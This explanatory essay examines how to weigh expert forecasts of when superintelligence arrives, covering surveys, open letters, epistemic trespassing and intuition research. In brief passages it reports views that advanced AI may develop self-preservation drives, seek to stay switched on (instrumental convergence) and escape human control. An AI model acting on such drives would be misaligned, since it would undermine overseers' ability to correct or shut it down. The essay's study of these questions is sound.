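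The paper bases its case for recursive self-improvement on the number of researchers. Only thousands now work on the most advanced AI, but companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of an expert-level AI system in parallel. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests the resulting feedback could compress years of progress into months or less, even after allowing for frictions. Stan reports that the paper also cites "tentative extrapolations" suggesting that AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

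In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reports that the authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain and list what could prevent it. AI companies might run short of computing power, some research tasks might be hard to automate, each further gain might be harder to achieve than the last, and training runs might take too long. Skeptics make the same points. The two sides seem to agree on which obstacles to consider but disagree about how much each will matter.

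Even so, none of the skeptics discussed earlier is among the dozen authors GovAI lists. Horvitz comes closest to being a convert. Reporters in the mid-2010s often cited him as a voice of restraint, though even then he thought small chances of disaster deserved some research. The author list also overlaps with that of an earlier paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published in May 2024 with Bengio as first author. A University of Oxford press notice (2024) named Hinton, Song, Stuart Russell (who co-wrote the standard AI textbook) and Andrew Yao (China's first Turing Award winner) among that paper's co-authors. Hinton, Bengio and Song co-wrote both papers, so some of the breadth of these lists comes from the same few senior people.

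A count of co-authors across the whole field would be better evidence than two prominent papers. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted collaborations, but for a different division, between AI safety research, which deals with deceptive or uncontrollable systems, and AI ethics research, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, it found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields.

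Those figures don't measure the split over timelines, since an ethics researcher may expect superintelligence soon and a safety researcher such as Barez may doubt the early dates. The study does make it plausible that people who worry about different things rarely write together. The known cases suggest the same is true of people who disagree about timelines. Proponents from different companies write papers together but seldom write with skeptics. A joint essay by *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors is an exception.

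### Shared knowledge

People with the same degree can go on to read very different things, and Field (2025) tested for this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Respondents needed graduate-level coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and then how much they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI.

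The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

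These clusters reflect views on control and risk, though they resemble a split between skeptics and proponents. In the question about "timelines", Field asked when people *should* build AGI, and those who saw AI as a tool wanted it built sooner. Someone in that cluster could easily expect superintelligence in 2028 and look forward to it.

Only two of the nine statements bear much on timelines. Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce it. Safety researchers scored much higher on the second statement, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. This puts the industry respondents on the doubters' side, but most of them presumably don't work at the few companies that build the most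 advanced models, so their answers shouldn't count as evidence about opinion inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

The safety researchers' averages come from very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3 percent of the sample, which is about ten people at most. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if exactly seven people had answered. Most of these researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's research. They may well be typical of safety researchers, but we can't tell from this survey.

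The most cited result is that 78 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the results table gives 77 percent. This is real common ground, since academics and people in industry also agreed on average, though less strongly than safety researchers. But the statement is mild enough that someone could agree with it and put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent. The response rate was also only about 10 percent, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

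The survey's clearest evidence of separate communities is that many respondents didn't know basic terms from the debate about AI risk. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as staying switched on, and most arguments that AI could escape human control rely on it. 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21 percent had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, or knew only the name.

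The evidence is thin for Field's suggestion that some skepticism about risk may come from not knowing this literature, though it could be true of some people. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that others overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to look the subject up. In a small experiment, Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rate the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance explained the skepticism, opinions should have changed a little more.

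Safety researchers had gaps too, and knew the machine-learning terms slightly less well than the others. Respondents on both sides of Field's divide therefore know the basics of machine learning, but many are unfamiliar with the literature that the most worried people rely on.

### Standards of evidence

Field also asked respondents what they found implausible in the text. One complained that its authors "extrapolate naively from a graph", and added that nobody with a scientific mind would do that. Forecasters such as Lifland and Cotra extrapolate from graphs as part of their work. They know that trends can change, but they think a measured trend is a better guide than a hunch about where progress will stop. The complaint is therefore about what should count as evidence, and new data on the same graph wouldn't resolve it.

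Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think that most of the long-term dispute is of this kind. They divide participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a more varied group who doubt that it can or will. In their view three questions separate the camps, and technical knowledge of today's systems can't settle any of them:

- whether something that isn't alive can be intelligent
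- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off

They trace the transformationalists' answers to a tradition that runs from the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge through the inventor Ray Kurzweil to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some in that tradition think the transformation is inevitable, while others, like Bostrom, think it is only likely.

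This explains well how LeCun and Bengio can expect different things from the same facts, but it was a better description in January 2025, when Fisher and Severini wrote it, than it is now. The METR report on Anthropic and the OpenAI research that followed, which Mother Jones compared in November 2026, both tried to measure how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR concluded that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase at its own company.

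Anthropic had redacted the most important data from the METR report, and a skeptic of the intelligence explosion objected that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and is one of the most alarmed people in the debate, agreed that more and better concrete evidence is what everyone needs most. So the two sides accept the same kind of evidence about how much AI speeds up research today, and they agree that there isn't enough of it. That is encouraging, but they still have no common standard for how far to extend a trend into the future.

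### Recognition, and what the open letters show

Rivals can still belong to one community if they treat one another as competent, and the senior researchers mostly do. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto about whether AI research poses an existential threat, and people don't usually agree to debate opponents they consider cranks.

Governments also treat them as one pool of experts. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit, thanks a review panel that included Bengio, Christiano and Narayanan. But the panel only commented on drafts, and the paper says it doesn't represent their views. The UK government attached a similar disclaimer to the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. Sitting on the same panel shows that officials respect all of these people, but not that they came to agree.

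Open letters are poor evidence of who expects superintelligence soon, though they are often used to show where experts stand. Marcus, a skeptic, and Bengio both signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, notes that the statement's signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as well as Hinton and Bengio.

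The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it too. That same week, he wrote on his blog that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction, and that he had taken the statement to mean that the risk deserves serious attention without panic. By October he was a critic, and Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, labeled the people who warn of extinction "doomsayers" and sided with reformers who work on present harms. A signatory can reject the most natural reading of the one-sentence statement, so nobody should count each signature as a forecast. Fisher and Severini similarly criticize UN Secretary-General António Guterres for presenting the statement as the uniform warning of the scientists who had built the technology.

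The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 divided people differently. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not. All five take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, so they differed over what to do about it. The political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry also signed, which is evidence of wide public concern but not of any technical claim.

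Concern about the pace of development has also spread among researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, though this too is a policy preference rather than a forecast.

Political factions don't line up with the two sides of the timeline dispute either. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions* (2026) warns against seeing the debate as a simple clash between two sides. It separates, for example, "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, from a nationalist "tech right" and from populists who distrust the companies. Its examples show that a person's employer reveals little about their views. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's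 president, helped found a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. His colleague Pachocki signed the September paper, which asks governments for safety requirements and a speed limit on AI progress.

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines that relate more closely to dates. The first holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, the second that humanity will lose control of it and probably die out, and the third that AI will replace much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree that superintelligence may come within a few years, but disagree about whether anyone could control it. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect slower progress. The timeline dispute is therefore between them and the other two groups,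 and some of the bitterest arguments about AI are between people who expect similar dates. Amadori and colleagues work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. They may have made the replacement camp sound more uniform than it is, though they acknowledge that it is the most mixed of the three.

Researchers on both sides mostly recognize one another as experts. Disagreement over who should be listened to is sharper between researchers and the investors, campaigners and politicians who quote them.

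### Jobs, money and friendships

The technical people on both sides share a job market. Christiano has moved between a laboratory, a nonprofit and government, and Irving between laboratories and government. Among those who forecast later dates, Karpathy used to work at OpenAI and Erdil used to work at Epoch AI, whose data nearly every forecaster uses.

That market contains a smaller, more closely knit group. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argued that AI safety had become a distinct epistemic community. They traced its ideas partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and described how members sustain the community through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Members take jobs in industry, universities and policy organizations. Many of the forecasters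 with early dates come from this community. Hinton and Bengio built their careers outside it and came to similar worries late, so their alarm is somewhat independent of the group.

The ties can be very close. Mother Jones called the nonprofits that fear existential risk "a small world", noting that Cotra and Christiano are married. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that one co-author of its Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR told the magazine that it takes no money from the laboratories, and stated in its report that no employee held Anthropic shares at the time. Spouses can disagree, but Christiano and Cotra have surely discussed these questions at home, so their alarm in November did not come from two separate inquiries, which matters when counting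 how many experts hold a view.

The skeptics in the earlier tables don't form a similar circle. Narayanan and Kapoor write together, but Marcus, Mitchell, Brooks and LeCun work in different places and doubt early superintelligence for different reasons. Prescod-Weinstein comes from another science. Their opinions are therefore more independent of one another, but they also have no shared forecast to test.

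Sharing a funder has affected the experts' dates less than one might expect. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra used to work, helped pay for her early work on timelines. It has also been a major funder of Epoch AI, where Erdil worked before he gave his date of 2045, and of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel chose 2050.

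## Which kinds of expertise bear on the date

Two researchers can share training, a funder and even a household and still know different things about when superintelligence will arrive. The date depends on whether companies get enough computing power and better algorithms, whether AI takes over much of AI research, whether its skill there carries over to other fields, and whether physics and economics allow fast progress. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. One of his examples is the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which takes geologists, climatologists and oceanographers as well as paleontologists to explain.

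| Part of the question | Who knows most | What they usually don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip engineers, data-center builders, analysts of chip supply | How much more capable the extra computing will make AI |
| Algorithmic progress | Researchers who train the leading models | Whether good ideas will keep coming at the present rate |
| Automation of AI research | Laboratory staff who delegate work to AI, and evaluators who measure the results | How AI will do at work that nobody delegates yet, such as choosing what to study |
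| Carry-over to other fields | People who practice those fields, and researchers who test AI on them | What later training methods will make possible |
| Physical and economic limits | Engineers, economists, people who run laboratories and factories | How far a much more capable AI could get around the limits they know |

Deep knowledge of one part does little to settle the date. If superintelligence by 2030 needs all five parts to go well, and a forecaster gives each an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of the whole is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. An expert who shows that one part is really 95 percent likely raises the total only to 39 percent. The actual parts are not independent, since clever algorithms can make up for scarce chips and good models bring in money for more chips, so multiplying would probably give too low an answer. But a chip engineer who knows exactly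 how many processors factories will make in 2029 still has to guess at most of the question.

Specialists can avoid this problem by making conditional claims. Ballantyne treats a claim of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows" as part of the speaker's own field. An economist can estimate how fast output would grow if AI could do all remote work by 2030, without taking a view on whether that will happen.

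### Doing research, and knowing enough to discuss it

A person can understand a field without being able to work in it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to advance a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with the people who advance it. Collins himself is the standard example. An *American Scientist* review of their later book explains that he spent so long among gravitational-wave physicists that he can pass for an expert in conversation, though he can't do their experiments or their mathematics.

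That book also describes lower levels of knowledge, which the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) summarize. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves in chess. Popular understanding goes deeper but is adequate only for settled science. The next level comes from reading a field's own papers, but someone reading alone may not know which papers specialists take seriously. A person who has read fifty AI papers at home may be at this level and believe they are well above it.

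Many timeline forecasters have interactional expertise in machine learning, and whether that is enough depends on the task. Collins and Evans suggest that critics may judge art better than artists do, because art exists for people to experience, whereas in science the people who do the work have the stronger claim to judge it. Deciding whether a new training method is sound looks like the scientific case, but estimating a date from fifty results across several fields is closer to the critic's job. A researcher who has spent years on one method has no obvious advantage at that.

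Collins and Evans also warn that, in the short term, the people most certain about a dispute are usually scientists one step outside its core set. Members of the core set keep hearing counterarguments and are slow to make up their minds, while those one step out learn about the dispute from colleagues and journals that leave out the complications. This is a reason to be equally wary of a cosmologist who says flatly that there is no risk of superintelligence and a physicist who is sure it will come in 2027. On Collins and Evans's view, scientists outside their own specialty have no more technical authority than other citizens.

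Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who make confident judgments in fields where they lack competence. The chemist Linus Pauling had two Nobel Prizes when he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but medical researchers who tested high doses didn't find the effects he promised. For Ballantyne, expertise requires both enough evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A superforecaster may be excellent at weighing evidence but have seen little of it about AI, while a scientist at an AI laboratory may see a lot of it but be bad at turning it into probabilities.

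He doesn't object to outsiders who investigate a question. His complaint is about confident answers, and he thinks trespassers should lower their confidence unless they have a good defense. He considers three:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. An AI researcher might say this of economics, but would need to know some economics to be sure.
- The speaker's own evidence is conclusive. It is then hard to explain why well-informed people are still arguing.
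- The speaker's skills carry over. This does happen. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster than others when they had to shoot at an underwater target at a new depth. But Ballantyne reads the wider research as showing that such transfer often fails, and that people whose skills haven't transferred often think they have.

The economist Noah Smith objects, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, that Ballantyne never explains who gets to assign intellectual territory, and that he overlooks the good that trespassers can do. The objection is especially strong here because the date of superintelligence falls within no single profession's expertise. Anyone who gives a date is trespassing on someone else's field, so a rule against trespassing would leave nobody to answer. Ballantyne's milder advice still applies. A forecaster who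 says which parts of an estimate come from other fields, and widens the range to allow for that, is easier to trust than one who gives a single year.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Much testimony about timelines is intuition. Christiano's three-year warning had no quantitative model behind it, and most company heads don't offer one either. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when such judgments deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career finding errors in judgment, and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and other professionals who judge well, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

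Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's rise, the price would already reflect it.

AI timelines only partly meet the first condition. The computing power that companies use to train AI has grown fairly steadily for years, and some test scores follow smooth trends. But superintelligence has never arrived before, so nobody knows which signs come shortly before it. The date also depends on politics, since a treaty or a war over chip factories could move it by years. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class as stock picking. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experts did no better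 at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and attribute this to the task rather than the experts.

The second condition fails more clearly. A person who forecast in 2020 that transformative AI would arrive in 2050 may wait thirty years for the answer, and will then have learned from a single case. Feedback on short-range questions is much better, since a researcher finds out within weeks whether a training run worked and within months whether the next model beat a given test score. Making hundreds of such guesses may train a researcher's intuition about the next model, but not about the next decade.

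Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Success with short-range questions can also make people confident about long-range ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A laboratory researcher who predicted the last three models correctly will probably sound sure about 2030 as well. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so that tone shouldn't count for much.

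This seems to favor forecasts from explicit models, and there is some evidence for that. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgment with mechanical methods such as formulas. The mechanical methods were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas do well when cues are weak because they apply the same rule every time. But they need similar past cases and stable conditions, and we have neither for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's model may therefore be no more accurate than Christiano's hunch. The model's advantage is that a critic such as Naam can find the assumption he rejects and say why.

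### What a non-specialist can check

Most readers can't judge these models or hunches directly. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could still have good reason to believe one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges (including those who award degrees) think of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

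A novice who can't tell whether an argument's premises are true can sometimes still notice that one expert answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that quick and polished replies may only show practice at debating. With timelines, a reader can check whether a skeptic addresses the measured trends, and whether a forecaster addresses the obstacles that could end those trends.

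Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman shows with probability theory that a second expert's agreement adds something only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If X and Y are the two experts and H is the claim, the condition is:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

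Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. The reader then hears one person, X, say that it will, and thinks X is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. The odds double to 2 to 4, a chance of 33 percent. If a second person, Y, is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds double again and the chance becomes 50 percent. But if Y would have agreed with X whether or not X was right, the chance stays at 33 percent, even if a hundred more people like Y agree. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 40 percent of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

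Y's agreement with X counts if Y worked from separate evidence, or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning and found none. So before counting the names under a forecast, a reader should try to find out how each person came to hold it. Goldman regards degrees and job titles as agreement by the people who awarded them, so they raise the same difficulty.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can predict an eclipse, but everyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. A forecast of superintelligence by 2030 will be similarly easy to check in 2030, but readers who have to decide before then have to rely on forecasts about nearer events.

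Goldman also separates strong experts, who know many of the true answers in a field, from weak ones, who know only the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Nobody can yet show that they know the date of superintelligence, so at most people can show that they are weak experts on that question. A later article, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues against having novices choose between experts at all. That may be right if the novice must pick a single expert to believe, but it is easier to decide separately whom to believe about chips and whom to believe about economic growth.

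### Whether a field of AI forecasting exists

In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave it more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He reached these estimates by dividing the problem among disciplines, much as the first table here does. For example, comparing AI models with brains required neuroscience as well as AI, and estimating the chance of explosive economic growth required growth economics and economic history.

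Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to rely only on AI researchers. He compared it to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting isn't their work. He also doubted that the subject would fit into a university department. Predicting when transformative AI will arrive seemed to him more like predicting who will win an election than like political science.

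He expected many readers to object that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, and to wait for a consensus among hundreds or thousands of experts in a mature field. He agreed with the description but gave three reasons not to wait. A consensus might come too late, as with a pandemic that experts can see coming but institutions aren't set up to handle. Critics who could refute the idea were also more likely to turn up if people took it seriously. And anyone who always demands a consensus first will never be early to notice something important, so he was willing to accept some risk of self-delusion.

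One can object that this lets insiders certify themselves. If there is no field, no outside body can say who is competent, and the people who have thought longest about the question become its experts by default. Karnofsky disclosed that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports he relied on. It had also commissioned the outside reviews, and it intended the reports to guide its grants. Two of the reports, on long-run economic growth and on past AI forecasts, had no outside review. Goldman adds to the worry by pointing out that a novice can hardly detect a bias that a whole research community shares.

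The answer seriously weakens one step in Karnofsky's argument. He said that his larger hypothesis, that this could be the most important century in history, seemed to have survived the reviews, and that he believed it more strongly after examining the details. But the economists reviewed the economics and the machine-learning researchers reviewed the comparison with brains, so an economist who found no error in the growth report hadn't endorsed a date.

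Karnofsky's case for acting holds up better, because it doesn't depend on the insiders being right. A 10 percent chance of something this large within fifteen years would justify preparation, and a critic who thinks the chance is 3 percent might still want some. He also seems to have been right that attention brings scrutiny. There are now full-time forecasters, evaluators such as METR, and critics who publish detailed replies. This is closer to a field than anything that existed in 2021, though Open Philanthropy has funded much of it.

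### The same questions for five speakers

If five people all say that superintelligence will probably arrive by 2030, the same questions apply to each of them. Which part of the problem do they work on, and can they advance that work or only discuss it? What have they learned from quick feedback? Which parts of their forecast fall outside their own field?

| Speaker | Counts as an expert on | Kind of expertise | Learned from quick feedback | Outside their field |
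|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning pioneer | Algorithmic progress | Contributory, though it can go out of date | Which ideas work in experiments | Chip supply, economics, often forecasting |
| Laboratory chief executive | Near-term computing power; use of AI in the company's own research | Contributory on plans and spending, sometimes only interactional on research | What new models can do and what customers buy | Obstacles in other industries, the longer term |
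| Superforecaster | Turning evidence into probabilities | Contributory in forecasting, often slight in AI | How short-range events turn out | Technical merits of AI research |
| Economist | Economic limits | Contributory | Little about long-run growth | What AI will be able to do |
| Minister | Laws, permits and treaties that affect the pace | Contributory in policy, usually secondhand on AI | What can get through parliament | Nearly all the technical parts |

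A pioneer's statement is most useful when it comes with a reason about algorithms, such as that a known weakness of neural networks has disappeared. Someone who left a laboratory years ago may understand the principles better than the current staff but not know what they tried last month. A chief executive knows about those recent experiments and can say how many chips the company has ordered. Amodei, a former researcher, needs less help with technical judgments than Altman does.

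Superforecasters have no special knowledge of any of the five parts, but they are probably the best of these groups at noticing that a confident story needs several things to go right. 80,000 Hours cautions that skill at near-term political and economic questions may not extend to a distant, unprecedented event. Economists can say what would slow the spread of a very capable system, or what the world would spend on chips if AI began to pay for itself. They have to rely on others to predict what the system will be able to do, so their forecasts are most useful when they are conditional on those abilities.

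A minister's statements are most useful to forecasters when they concern things he can influence, such as whether his government will approve ten new power stations for data centers or sign a treaty that limits training runs.

None of the five knows much about whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields, which researchers still dispute. A reader who wants to know how close AI is to matching the best biologists would do better to ask biologists who use it every day.

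### Citations and doctorates

A researcher's citation count shows how much other scientists have used their work, but people often treat it as a measure of forecasting skill. Bengio's enormous count is an excellent reason to listen to him on how neural networks learn, but it is little evidence that he can predict when superintelligence will arrive. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone who publishes AI papers may specialize in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Readers also can't use citation counts to choose between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who disagree but all have very large counts.

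The opposite mistake is to dismiss forecasters because they lack a doctorate in computer science. Collins and Evans argue that the important distinction is between specialists and non-specialists, whether or not they hold certificates, and they count people who learned a specialty through experience as full experts in it. Kokotajlo studied philosophy, but he has spent years making AI forecasts. A doctorate in machine learning would help him judge a new training method but wouldn't teach him to combine that judgment with knowledge of chip supply and economics, and no university awards a doctorate in that.

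Experience has to be of the right kind. Someone may argue about AI online for ten years without learning how often they were right. A more useful guide is whether a forecaster has published dated predictions with probabilities, whether specialists have checked the reasoning, and what the forecaster changed in response to mistakes.

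## How to read surveys of experts

A survey collects hundreds of experts' opinions and reports the median, which seems to spare readers from choosing between experts. Two series of surveys are often cited in arguments about timelines. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish AI research since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month since the summer of 2025. LEAP's 2050 date for AGI came from the eighth round, or "wave".

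The latest dates from the two series are hard to reconcile. The AI Impacts results published in September 2026 give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. HLMI includes physical work and the institute's AGI doesn't, so one would expect HLMI to come later, yet it got the earlier date. Before taking either year as the view of experts, a reader should find out whom the organizers invited, who replied, how the organizers worded the question, and when people answered it.

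### Whom the organizers invited

For its surveys, AI Impacts writes to every author it can find who has published at certain venues, rather than choosing people by reputation, according to its *FAQ*. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has used five conferences and a journal. This rule stops the organizers from favoring people they agree with. But it also means that an "AI researcher" in these surveys can be someone with a single recent paper on a narrow subject, who may never have thought much about when machines will match people.

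The rule also misses many of the people who know new systems best. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest edition, notes that the survey's authors think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. Readers therefore can't tell from the results whether opinion inside OpenAI or Anthropic differs from opinion in universities.

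The Forecasting Research Institute picks the experts on its LEAP panel and deliberately looks beyond computer science. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, fewer than a quarter of them computer scientists. There were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That mix is defensible for a question that depends on economics and policy as well as algorithms, but most people who read that "AI experts" expect AGI around 2050 will assume that those experts all build AI. The institute reports its superforecasters (58 in that wave) and members of the public separately.

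Both groups may lean toward optimism about what AI can achieve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent optimistic researchers. This seems likely, since a student who expects little progress in AI will probably study something else.

News reports often use the same word, "researchers", for much smaller groups. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people online in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that no journal had reviewed. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

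### Who replied

Most people who receive an invitation from AI Impacts ignore it, and the share who reply has fallen with each edition.

| AI Impacts edition | When people answered | Researchers counted | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | Mid-2022 | 738 | 17% | About 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
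| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the latest edition of AI Impacts' survey. On its website, AI Impacts calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the previous edition had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

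A 10 percent response rate is normal for a very large survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10 percent. The answers can still be badly skewed if the people who didn't respond would have answered differently.

One of those who refused to take the survey was Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. He told *Scientific American* in January 2024 that he had declined because many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. If many others refused for the same reason, the survey would have lost some of the least worried researchers, who may also predict the latest dates.

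AI Impacts has checked for this problem more thoroughly than most survey organizers do. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It offered about $50 to give people without strong feelings a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few people could have quit because of the questions about extinction. In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including those of organizations known for their concern about AI, and saw no consistent effect on who replied.

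The best of these checks compares respondents with one another. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm. Their median probability of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5 percent, the same as the whole group's.

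These checks mostly concern the answers about risk, though, and someone can think AI is dangerous without expecting it soon. There is less evidence about dates, and some of it points the other way. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for that imbalance alone would have given an earlier date than 2047.

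AI Impacts is too relaxed about people like Dietterich. It mentions a poll which suggested that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, and says that even this would have a small effect. But a tenth of the non-respondents in 2023 would be almost 1,600 people, more than half as many as took part. If they had all replied and given very late dates, the median date would have been later than about four-fifths of the current answers. This is a worst case, and the poll had only 12 replies, two of which gave such a reason, but these numbers alone can't rule out a substantial bias.

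### How the organizers worded the question

Wording has the largest known effect on the date a survey produces. The clearest example is the gap between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for automating whole occupations ("full automation of labor"). Both dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 edition.

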